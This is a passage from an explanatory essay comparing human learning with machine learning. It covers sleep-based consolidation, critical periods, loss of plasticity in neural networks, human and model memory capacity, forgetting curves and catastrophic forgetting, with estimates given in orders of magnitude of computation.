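| Full sleep cycle | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and SEAL improved nearly as much without the rest of the cycle. Consolidation mattered more when the model had to learn two unfamiliar languages one after the other. A standard model lost most of its progress, while one with three stages of consolidation translated both languages almost as well as if it had learned each alone.

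These results suggest that offline processing can help a machine that keeps learning. "Offline" here means only that the model isn't taking in new data, and an offline period can be as short as a few passes over a text.

### What a machine gains by staying awake

The gain from learning without sleep depends on how much of the night the brain spends learning. If sleep only maintained living cells, a machine could learn for 24 hours a day instead of 16, which would raise throughput by a factor of 1.5. The benchmark of 10^24 FLOP includes sleep, so excluding that third would leave about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP for learning and add 0.18 orders of magnitude to headroom.

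If every continual learner needs offline processing, and the brain spends most of sleep on it, a machine would have to do the same work and would save no computation. But it could keep taking in experience while doing so. The brain probably has to stop because replaying memories uses many of the same circuits as perception and movement. Dolphins partly avoid this by sleeping with one half of the brain at a time. A machine can go further by running one copy that gathers experience and another that consolidates it, then combining what they have learned.

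For each 24 hours of experience, such a machine would need 12 hours of consolidation on other chips. It would learn 1.5 times as much per day as a brain of the same speed, but use 1.5 times as much computation. Throughput would rise, while training efficiency and headroom would stay the same.

The truth is probably between these cases, so not needing sleep would add between 0 and 0.18 orders of magnitude to headroom. A machine could also depart from the brain's ratio of one hour offline for every two awake. It could consolidate for ten hours after an hour of scarce, valuable experience, or hardly at all when fresh data is plentiful. As with rehearsal, more time offline would raise sample efficiency but take more computation.

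## Maturation schedules and critical periods

The human brain takes decades to mature. Some circuits are still developing in a person's twenties, while others become much harder to change during childhood. An artificial network has its full size from the first step of training, and its developers control how much each step changes it. These differences seem to give AI an advantage, unless having an immature brain helps children learn.

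### From surplus synapses to a mature network

A child's brain reaches adult volume around age six, but its wiring keeps changing for much longer. Young brains form far more synapses than they keep. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, synapse density peaks at two to three years of age. It then falls as the brain removes many of them, a process called pruning. Experience keeps some synapses active, and these are more likely to survive.

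Pruning takes longest in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control. *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* reports that it continues there into a person's twenties. The surplus of synapses is also largest there, and smallest in the areas that first process sight, sound and touch. *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* reports that about half of all prefrontal synapses disappear between adolescence and adulthood. The exact timing is uncertain because young human brains are rarely available for study. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* notes that an influential early study included only one brain from a person between the ages of 7 and 25.

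Myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals, develops in a similar order. *Myelination across cortical hierarchies and depths in humans and macaques* explains that sensory and motor areas get it early, while areas that combine information from across the brain get it late. In people, myelination continues into early adulthood. In chimpanzees, it ends long before puberty, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

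*Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) uses scans of 3,802 people to map how the brain's network of long-distance connections changes with age. The overall direction of change shifted at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. The network's efficiency, a measure of how few links separate any two regions, peaked at 29. But efficiency fell during the first nine years, when children learn a great deal, so it is a poor guide to how well a brain learns.

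AI developers also prune trained networks, and can often delete 90% of the connections with little loss of accuracy. But a network that starts out that small usually learns less well. The brain's early surplus of connections may help learning in the same way, by providing a larger set from which useful connections can be kept.

### The energy demands of a child's brain

An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined two kinds of brain scan to estimate the share at younger ages, comparing the brain's glucose use with the energy the whole body uses at rest. The share was 53% for newborn boys and 60% for newborn girls, and it peaked at about 66% in childhood. Older estimates, cited in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental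 plasticity*, put the peak at birth, at 87%, and the share for five-year-olds at 44%.

Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains need the most energy. As the brain's demand falls later in childhood, growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the body slows its growth to leave more energy for the brain, which would help explain why human childhood is so long. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it, since evolution could have slowed growth for another reason, such as giving children more time to learn before they compete with adults.

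A machine's network doesn't compete with a growing body for energy. The childhood peak in brain energy use has little effect on the benchmark for lifetime learning, which assumes a constant 10^15 FLOP/s. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) says that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's. Even if a brain performed twice as many operations for its first 15 years, the total over 30 years would rise only from 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would narrow the gap between AI training and human learning by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude. The change is probably smaller, because much of the extra energy goes into building the brain.

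### How critical periods open and close

A critical period is a span of development when experience can easily reshape a brain circuit. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the classic example by sewing one eye of a kitten shut. When they opened it weeks later, the eye worked, but few neurons in the visual cortex responded to it. Kittens were vulnerable from about the fourth week to the end of the third month. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect.

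The damage comes from competition between the two eyes' synapses. Many neurons in the visual cortex receive signals from both eyes, and they strengthen the synapses that help make them fire. With one eye shut, the other eye's synapses take over. For this competition to work properly, the receiving neuron must respond to well-timed input and not to random activity. Inhibitory neurons called parvalbumin cells make this possible by quickly silencing their neighbors. These cells mature some time after birth, and the critical period opens once their inhibition is strong enough.

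In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Closing one eye had no effect on their visual cortex until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect. Michela Fagiolini and Hensch later showed that diazepam could open the critical period early in normal mice and could still open one in the mutant mice in adulthood. In 2010 Derek Southwell and colleagues transplanted immature inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into young mice. A second critical period opened when the transplanted cells reached the age at which the mouse's own cells had opened the first. The schedule therefore depends more on the maturity of these inhibitory neurons than on the age of the animal.

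Other molecules close the critical period by suppressing plasticity. As it ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net hardens around many parvalbumin cells and stabilizes their connections. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in adult rats with an enzyme. Closing an eye then shifted the responses of the visual cortex, as it does in young rats. Other teams restored plasticity in adult rodents by giving them the antidepressant fluoxetine or by removing Lynx1, a protein that weakens the effect of the transmitter acetylcholine. In both cases, the animals recovered vision in an eye that had been shut since infancy.

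These experiments show that an adult brain can keep much of its youthful plasticity in reserve. They mostly concern one circuit in rodents, though, and reopening a critical period may put memories at risk. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala, a region that stores fear memories, before teaching adult mice to fear a sound. Hearing the sound repeatedly without harm then erased the fear permanently, as it does in very young mice. In ordinary adults, the fear tends to return. The nets seem to protect what an animal has learned, so a brain without such limits on plasticity would learn more easily but might also lose more.

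The maturation schedule is therefore only partly a hardware limit. A machine could use the brain's learning rule without that schedule, but it might still need a way to protect old knowledge.

### Learning a language at different ages

Language is the best-studied case in people. Proposed ages for the end of its critical period range from 12 months, for speech sounds, to 18 years, according to *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*. Nearly all hearing children grow up surrounded by speech, so much of the evidence on learning a first language late comes from deaf people who first encountered a sign language years after birth. Many of them never master its grammar as fully as people who signed from infancy.

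Most research concerns second languages. People who start young usually end up more proficient, but this alone doesn't show when learning ability declines. Suppose mastering a language takes ten years and learning ability drops sharply at 15. Anyone who starts after age five will not master it, even though their learning ability didn't decline at five.

Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, separated the two using 669,498 people's answers to an online grammar quiz. The quiz spread widely because it guessed each person's native language and dialect. With so many people, the researchers could compare learners of the same age who had started at different ages, and those who had started at the same age but practiced for different lengths of time. They modeled proficiency as

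proficiency = 1 − e^(−E × R)

R is the learning rate added up over the years since a person first encountered English, and E reflects how much exposure to English their type of learner gets. At a constant rate, a learner closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to full mastery each year. A learner who would close 86% of the gap in ten years would close only 63% in the same time at half the rate.

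In the best-fitting model, the rate of grammar learning stayed constant until age 17.4 and then dropped. Because grammar takes so long to learn, people who moved to an English-speaking setting had to start by about age 10 to 12 to reach a native level. Native speakers kept improving slightly until around 30. The decline is easy to miss in short studies because adults learn faster than children in the first few months.

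Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added more people, weighted harder questions more appropriately and allowed the learning rate to change more smoothly. Their estimates ranged from 17.9 to 18.3 years, with margins of error of about a year. They describe the original result as a drop of about 50%.

van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, argued that a single age for everyone is an artifact. When they analyzed each kind of learner separately, a smooth decline fitted native speakers, bilinguals and early immigrants better. Only later immigrants and people who learned outside English-speaking countries showed a sudden change, at 19.0 and 18.6 years. They suggest that schooling explains it.

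This objection is serious because the model of Hartshorne and colleagues assumes that each kind of learner gets the same amount of English at every age. If people practice less after leaving school, this would appear in the model as a loss of ability, and a larger sample can't fix this. The data are good evidence that late starters learn less grammar, but weak evidence that the brain changes abruptly at 17 or 18.

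### Can learning alone close the window?

Learning itself could make people less able to learn later. As a child masters one language, the circuits involved may settle into a form that makes a second language harder to learn. If this happened in every system that learns well, machines would have critical periods too, and AI would gain nothing from lacking the brain's maturation schedule.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested for these effects in two kinds of language model, each with about 130 million parameters. Some models learned German or Finnish first and then English, while others learned both languages together. Every model made six passes over 600 million tokens per language, so only the order differed.

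The models that learned English after their first language ended up about as good at it as the models that learned both languages at once, or slightly better. In people, late learners do worse. The late-learning models also forgot almost all of their first language once training on it stopped, whereas adults who emigrate usually keep theirs. Going over each language 48 times instead of six made little difference.

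Constantinescu and colleagues then reduced plasticity after the models had learned their first language, by penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for that language. The models showed both human patterns, keeping more of their first language and learning English less well. A penalty strong enough to fully preserve the first language made English almost impossible to learn.

The experiment refutes the claim that successful learning always produces a critical period. It is weaker evidence that biology produces the critical period in humans, since a brain may respond to experience in ways a language model doesn't. The models also differed from children who grow up bilingual, who come close to native speakers. Models that learned both languages together did worse in English than models that learned only English.

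### Is it better to start small?

Closing a critical period can protect knowledge, and some researchers think immaturity helps children acquire it. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn grammar well because they can remember only small pieces of what they hear. She called this the "less is more" hypothesis.

Suppose a word has three parts that each carry a piece of its meaning. An adult who remembers the whole word has to work out which parts go with which pieces of meaning. The parts can be combined in seven ways, and so can the pieces of meaning, which makes 49 possible pairings. A child who catches only one part and one piece of meaning has only one pairing to consider. Newport noted that people who learn sign language late often use complex signs as fixed wholes, while early learners build them from parts.

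In 1993 Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea with a small neural network. It read sentences from an artificial language one word at a time and predicted the next word. Many sentences had clauses between the subject and its verb, so the network had to remember whether the subject was singular or plural. It failed when it trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when he erased its memory after every three or four words at first, then let it remember longer stretches.

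Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not find this benefit in 1999. Their networks learned better when trained on the full language from the start, and the advantage grew as the language became more like English. They attributed Elman's failure to train a network this way partly to the extremely weak connections it began with. They also argued that a network doesn't have to be made to start small, because it learns relations between neighboring words first anyway. Those are the easiest to learn, and longer ones build on them.

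Recent results mostly favor Rohde and Plaut. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter. In its first year, many teams presented text in order of difficulty, but this rarely improved results consistently. The winning team changed the network's design instead.

Limiting a model's memory has worked somewhat better than training it on simple text. In 2025 Masato Mita and colleagues trained small language models on speech to children, restricting how much preceding text the models could use and then gradually relaxing the limit. These models did better on grammar tests than models with a full or fixed memory. Developers of large models also often start with short stretches of text and lengthen them later, but mainly to save computation. If limited memory does help early learning,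 developers can get the benefit by restricting a model's memory temporarily.

### Machines that become harder to teach

Artificial networks don't mature on a biological schedule, but poor early training data can still do them lasting harm. In 2019 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained an image-recognition network on blurred photographs before switching to sharp ones, much like the change in a child's vision when cataracts are removed. If the blur lasted beyond the first few dozen passes through the data, the network's accuracy never fully recovered, even after long training on sharp photographs. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, presumably because they contain the same fine edges as upright ones.

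Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers.

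*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of it on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned.

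At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese slightly faster. Eventually every model became slower. Small models declined almost immediately, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh cycle. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, so abrupt changes of language weren't the only cause. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began, T, grew with the number of parameters, P:

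T = 1.3 × 10^-5 × P^0.83

With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, a billion-parameter model would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits Jacob Springer and colleagues' 2025 finding that a model of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens. For a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, beyond most current training runs. But such a model is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, so the extrapolation is very rough.

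The formula also suggests that Constantinescu and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see a loss of plasticity. Their longest runs covered about 29 billion tokens of the first language, while a model of that size should start to lose plasticity after more than 200 billion. A child hears far fewer words and has far more synapses than the model has parameters, so this kind of loss is an unlikely explanation for human critical periods.

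### Keeping a network plastic

Nobody has found a single cause for the loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw parameters grow and many units become almost inactive, including over 95% of the units in one layer of one model. But none of these changes matched the loss in every model.

Several remedies work at least partly:

- Dohare and colleagues continually reset a tiny fraction of the least useful units to fresh random values, which kept their networks learning through thousands of tasks.
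- Stronger weight decay stops parameters from growing. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that it makes language models easier to adapt, though it raises their loss before adaptation.
- *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) recommends larger learning steps. As parameters grow, a step of the same size changes them proportionally less, and raising the step size again can restore some plasticity.
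- *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the problem shrinks when tasks change gradually, so developers can blend an old task into a new one.

Most of these methods take little extra computation. If they fail, developers can train a new network from scratch on old and new data, which restores plasticity but repeats all the earlier computation. Resetting units or taking larger steps can damage existing knowledge, much as dissolving perineuronal nets made fear memories easier to erase.

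### What a machine gains from setting its own schedule

Starting at full size mainly saves a machine time, because it doesn't have to wait two decades for a prefrontal cortex to mature before it can learn to plan. How much time it saves depends on whether children's learning is limited more by brain maturation or by the need to gather experience. For grammar, experience seems to be the greater limit, since learning takes many years even when the rate is at its highest.

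Training a neural network at full size from the start probably doesn't improve efficiency, and developers may save computation by starting small, as the brain does in some respects. In 2024 Wenyu Du and colleagues briefly trained a small language model, stacked copies of its layers to make one with 7 billion parameters, and continued training. The larger model needed 194 billion tokens to match a conventional one trained on 300 billion, so growing the network made training about 1.5 times as efficient.

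Staying plastic could save computation as well as time. Suppose a person's learning rate for everything, not only grammar, halves at 18. The person would then spend the last 12 years of the 30-year benchmark learning at the lower rate. A brain that stayed fully plastic could do the same learning in six years.

| Learning rate after 18 | Years a fully plastic brain would need | Gain in orders of magnitude |
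|---|---|---|
| Half | 24 | 0.10 |
| One-tenth | 19.2 | 0.19 |
| Almost zero | Just over 18 | 0.22 |

Even the extreme case adds less than 0.25 orders of magnitude. The real gain is probably below 0.1, because adults learn most professional skills after 18 and often learn them well. The gain would be larger for a machine that kept learning for the equivalent of centuries, if it could also avoid the loss of plasticity that comes with long training.

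Unlike a person's brain, a network can also be saved while it is still easy to teach. Developers can then train a copy of it whenever they need a new skill. Each skill would require new training, but they would not have to repeat the early training that produced the saved network.

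## Forgetting and limited memory

People forget much of what they study, so perfect memory looks like one of a machine's clearest advantages. Human memory is limited in three ways: people can hold only a few things in mind at once, they store a limited amount over a lifetime, and they gradually lose what they have stored or become unable to retrieve it. An AI would gain something different from escaping each limit.

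### A few items at a time

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person refreshes them, for example by silently repeating a phone number. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four chunks, or groups of items that a person knows as a unit. The digits 911007101123 are too many to remember one by one, but most people can remember them as the four chunks 911, 007, 101 and 123.

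Capacity also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colors and one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when they couldn't rehearse silently, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair of words. Knowledge therefore lets people hold more information in mind by making the chunks larger.

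The closest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the stretch of text it can refer to directly. In 2024 Google released a model with a window of a million tokens. By Patel's figures, a person takes about a month to hear and read that much.

A window this large needs a lot of computer memory, because the model keeps numbers from every layer for every token. A model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B would need about 330 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than twice as much as for its parameters. The same text takes up about 4 megabytes on a disk. Models don't use everything in a long window equally well. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues asked models questions that shared few words with the facts needed to answer them. Most of the models scored less than half as well when the facts were in 32,000 tokens of text as when they were in short texts.

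It is hard to say how much a small working memory hinders human learning, since people can write things down and build larger chunks with practice. It is also unclear whether the limit comes from the brain's cells or from its algorithm.

### What a person stores in a lifetime

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much an adult remembers. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out at the other end.

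Landauer collected experiments in which people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables and took a test minutes to days later. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, which showed how many correct answers were guesses. He converted the remaining correct answers into bits and divided by the study time. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

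An experiment with photographs shows how such a conversion can work. In 1970 the psychologist Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs once, for 5 or 10 seconds each. Later, when people saw an old photograph beside a new one, they picked the old one about 90% of the time. Suppose the brain stores each photograph as a random code of b bits. If the new photograph happens to have the same code as any of the 2,560 old ones, both pictures look familiar, so the person has to guess and is wrong half the time. The error rate is then

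0.10 = ½ × (1 − e^(−2,560/2^b))

which gives b = 13.5 bits, or about 1.4 to 2.7 bits per second of viewing. Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, give Landauer's own range as 10 to 14 bits per item.

At two bits per second, 70 years of waking life would add up to about 3 × 10^9 bits. Landauer's other methods gave results of the same order of magnitude, so people usually quote the estimate as 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowing a language takes about 12.5 million bits. Word meanings account for nearly all of this, assuming 300 bits for each of 40,000 words and idioms.

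The estimate could be too low. Merkle points out that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. A test also reveals only the information needed to pass it, and telling a beach from a kitchen takes less detail than telling two similar beaches apart. The estimate could also be too high, because multiplying two bits per second by a lifetime ignores later forgetting and assumes that people learn all day as intensively as they do in an experiment. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

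Even ten times as much would be tiny compared with what the brain's synapses could hold. At a little over four bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses could hold more than 4 × 10^14 bits, about 400,000 times Landauer's figure. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly.

### What a network stores per parameter

Researchers can measure how much an artificial network stores more directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with random details such as a birth date, university and employer. Because the facts were random, the models could not work them out and had to store them. The models stored about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times.

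In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random token sequences and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of two to four bits.

At those rates, Landauer's 10^9 bits would fit into a model with 250 to 500 million parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters could hold thousands of times as much. The larger model stores at least 200,000 times as much per connection as the brain seems to, so it would gain little from more capacity.

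The brain's advantage is that it stores things quickly. People recognized most of the photographs after seeing them once, while the models needed hundreds of exposures to fill their capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without junk. Adding a special marker to the useful text, much like naming the website it came from, raised this to half.

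### How quickly knowledge fades

In 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting by learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. He called the reduction in study time "savings". If a list takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, the savings are 20%. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), with Dros spending 70 hours as the only subject. They also reported results from Mack and Seitz, who took part in an earlier German replication.

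| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four people forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Dros's low score after 31 days may reflect the schedule, because he learned all the lists for that interval early on, when he was learning faster. His savings were 9% when measured in time instead of repetitions.

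People forget meaningful material more slowly than meaningless material. A 2015 article from the American Federation of Teachers reports that students lost about 28% of what they had learned on tests that required them to recall facts, and 16% on tests such as multiple choice. These averages mix short and long delays, though.

Some knowledge lasts for decades. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned in school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Loterre's scientific thesaurus entry *permastore effect* describes rapid forgetting for about six years, after which the remaining knowledge stayed stable for 25 years or more. It then declined again, possibly because the people tested were old. How much people remembered depended on how well they had originally learned the language.

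A forgotten memory may still be stored. People often fail to recall a name but recognize it immediately when they hear it. Someone who can no longer recite a list may also relearn it faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings, which shows that traces of the list remained.

### How much study time goes to relearning

Ebbinghaus's curve gives a rough estimate of how much time perfect retention could save a student. Suppose the student spends 10 hours learning some material, then relearns it to the same level a day later, again six days after that, and once more after another 31 days. By Ebbinghaus's figures, these reviews would take 66%, 75% and 79% of the original time.

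If reviews do nothing to slow later forgetting, the three reviews take 6.6, 7.5 and 7.9 hours, or 22 hours in total. That total is too high, because reviews do slow forgetting. When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of 12 syllables every day, he needed 16.5 repetitions on the first day, then 11, 7.5, 5, 3 and 2.5. Each session took roughly two-thirds as many repetitions as the one before. If the student's percentages apply to the previous session instead of the original one, the reviews take 6.6, 4.9 and 3.9 hours.

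If a student spends 10 hours learning school facts, forgets 16% or 28% of them before each review, and needs the same percentage of the original time to relearn them, each review would take 1.6 or 2.8 hours.

| Assumption | Hours of review | Share of all study time | Saving from perfect retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense syllables, reviews don't slow forgetting | 22 | 69% | 3.2 times |
| Nonsense syllables, each review slows forgetting | 15.5 | 61% | 2.5 times |
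| School facts, 28% forgotten before each review | 8.4 | 46% | 1.8 times |
| School facts, 16% forgotten before each review | 4.8 | 32% | 1.5 times |

The school rows are more realistic for most education, though they rely on a guess about how test scores relate to relearning time. The time saved by perfect retention also depends on how much a student reviews. A student who never reviews would save no time, but would know more afterward. People also often understand something better the second time, so some review would be useful even with perfect retention.

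### Why synapses forget

Any network of fixed size that keeps learning, whether biological or artificial, has to forget. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) illustrates this with the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. The network stores a pattern by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. With n neurons, it can store about 0.138n random patterns. Beyond that point, it suddenly can't recall any of them. If old patterns fade gradually, the network never reaches this limit and can keep learning.

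The problem is worse when synapses have a limited range of strengths. Suppose each synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory changes it with probability q. New memories keep overwriting the changes that stored an old one, so its signal fades exponentially until random variation hides it. With N synapses, this happens after about

t = ln(q√N) / q

new memories. For 10^14 synapses and a q of 1%, that is only about 1,150 memories, and 100 times as many synapses would add just 230. A smaller q makes memories last longer but also makes them fainter. The longest possible lifetime is about 3.7 million memories, each barely detectable even when new.

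In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way to make memories both strong and lasting. In their cascade model, synapses of the same strength can differ in how easily they change. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same, but it becomes harder to weaken. Synapses that change easily store new memories, and those that resist change preserve old ones.

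In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) improved on this by letting fast and slow processes within each synapse affect each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and the tubes get narrower along the row. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Liquid poured into it soon reaches the second beaker but takes a long time to reach the last. Liquid also flows back from the large beakers to the small ones, so an old change keeps influencing the synapse's strength. Each extra beaker roughly quadruples how long a memory can last.

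The table shows how memory lifetime, measured in new memories stored, grows with the number of synapses. The last column omits constant factors, so its values are only rough.

| Type of synapse | New memories | Growth of lifetime | With 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, changes easily | Strong | log N | 32 |
| Simple, rarely changes | Very faint | √N | 10 million |
| Cascade | Strong | √N | 10 million |
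| Benna and Fusi | Strong | N/log N | 3 trillion |

A person who stored one memory every waking second would store 10 million in about six months and 1.5 billion in 70 years. If the brain has synapses like those Benna and Fusi modeled, it could hold well over a lifetime of memories.

These results are upper limits because they assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse. The models also treat memories as random and unrelated, while real memories overlap and people rehearse them. Benna and Fusi predict that a memory's signal falls as time to the power of −0.5. Ebbinghaus and his successors measured savings, the reduction in effort when relearning something. Savings fell much more slowly, roughly as time to the power of −0.09 to −0.17 in Murre and Dros's fits. But savings and signal strength are different measures, so this doesn't refute the model.

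Moving memories between brain areas can also make them last longer, and this may happen between the hippocampus and neocortex during sleep. In one example from *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, passing memories from fast-learning to slow-learning areas extended their lifetime from three years to more than thirty.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Artificial networks can forget how to do an old task while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a standard test that Zenke and Laborieux describe, a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones almost perfectly, but after it trains on twos and threes, its accuracy on the first pair drops nearly to the level of guessing. The same network can learn all ten digits together, so it forgets because of how it learns, not because it lacks capacity.

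Constantinescu and colleagues protected the connections that matter most for old tasks, which works while the network has spare capacity. But *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling* explains that a network that only protects old memories eventually fills up, and then can neither store new memories nor retrieve old ones. A network can keep learning indefinitely if it forgets gradually.

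Forgetting is only partly a limit of the brain's hardware, since a machine that runs the same algorithm with the same number of connections would also have to overwrite old memories. Unlike a brain, though, a machine can add parameters or store knowledge outside the network.

### Keeping records and learning from them

Computers can store information exactly at little cost. All the words a person hears and reads by adulthood would take up less than a gigabyte as text. A program can search such a record and copy the relevant passages into a model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The record doesn't fade, and adding a fact to it takes a fraction of a second.

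But looking something up differs from having learned it. A search can miss a passage that uses different words from the question, or one that matters only when combined with several others. Thousands of earlier cases shape an experienced doctor's sense of what is normal, so the doctor may notice when a new case is unusual. A search engine can find similar cases only after someone decides what to search for.

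Putting new knowledge into a model's parameters is much harder. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues tried to teach a model with 8 billion parameters the contents of 265 articles and books, about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the original texts didn't help. They then had another model rewrite the material as 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as much. Training on the new text raised the first model's accuracy on questions about the material from 39% to 56%. Letting the original model search the texts instead raised it to 60%.

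New knowledge can also damage what a model already knows. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then tested its older knowledge:

| Method | Drop in score on older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all parameters | 89% |
| Training a small added set of parameters, called an adapter | 71% |
| Changing only the memory slots most specific to the new facts | 11% |

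The last method taught the model as many new facts as the other methods did. It needs a network with many memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token, so learning new facts has little effect on what the model already knows.

Adapters also have limited memory. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested how many random sequences adapters could memorize when added to trained language models. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least two bits per adapter parameter. But on several smaller models, adapters trained on the largest set of sequences showed no measurable memorization after 16,000 training steps. They had learned the general properties of random text without memorizing any one sequence. However, the measure doesn't count partly learned sequences, and random text is unusually hard for a model trained on real language.

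Another approach uses a model's context window to help train it. In 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave one copy of a model an example, then trained a second copy to respond as the first did without seeing the example. The second copy learned new skills and facts better than with ordinary training and forgot less. The sleep cycle of Behrouz and colleagues also reduced forgetting. These results suggest that better training methods can solve much of the problem, but none of the experiments came close to testing years of continuous learning.

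### Does forgetting help people generalize?

In 2017 Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that forgetting is useful because it removes outdated information and keeps the brain from fitting its behavior too closely to particular past events. For example, someone who has met a hundred dogs needs to know what dogs are generally like and can forget how each one was standing.

Morris and colleagues found something similar in language models. They separated what a model knew about particular training texts from what it knew about language in general. Models trained on small datasets mostly memorized them. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about each text and learned more about language in general. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't memorize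 most of that text.

If people generalize from language better than models do, limited storage is probably not the reason. A brain with 4 × 10^14 bits of storage would have about two million bits for every token a person hears or reads by adulthood. That is easily enough to record every word, though not everything the eyes take in.

A machine also doesn't have to choose between details and general knowledge. It can keep an exact record of its experience and separately train a network to extract the patterns. Methods such as strong weight decay can stop the network from memorizing details without deleting any of the record. If an ignored detail later turns out to be important, the machine can learn from the record again, which a person who has forgotten the detail can't do.

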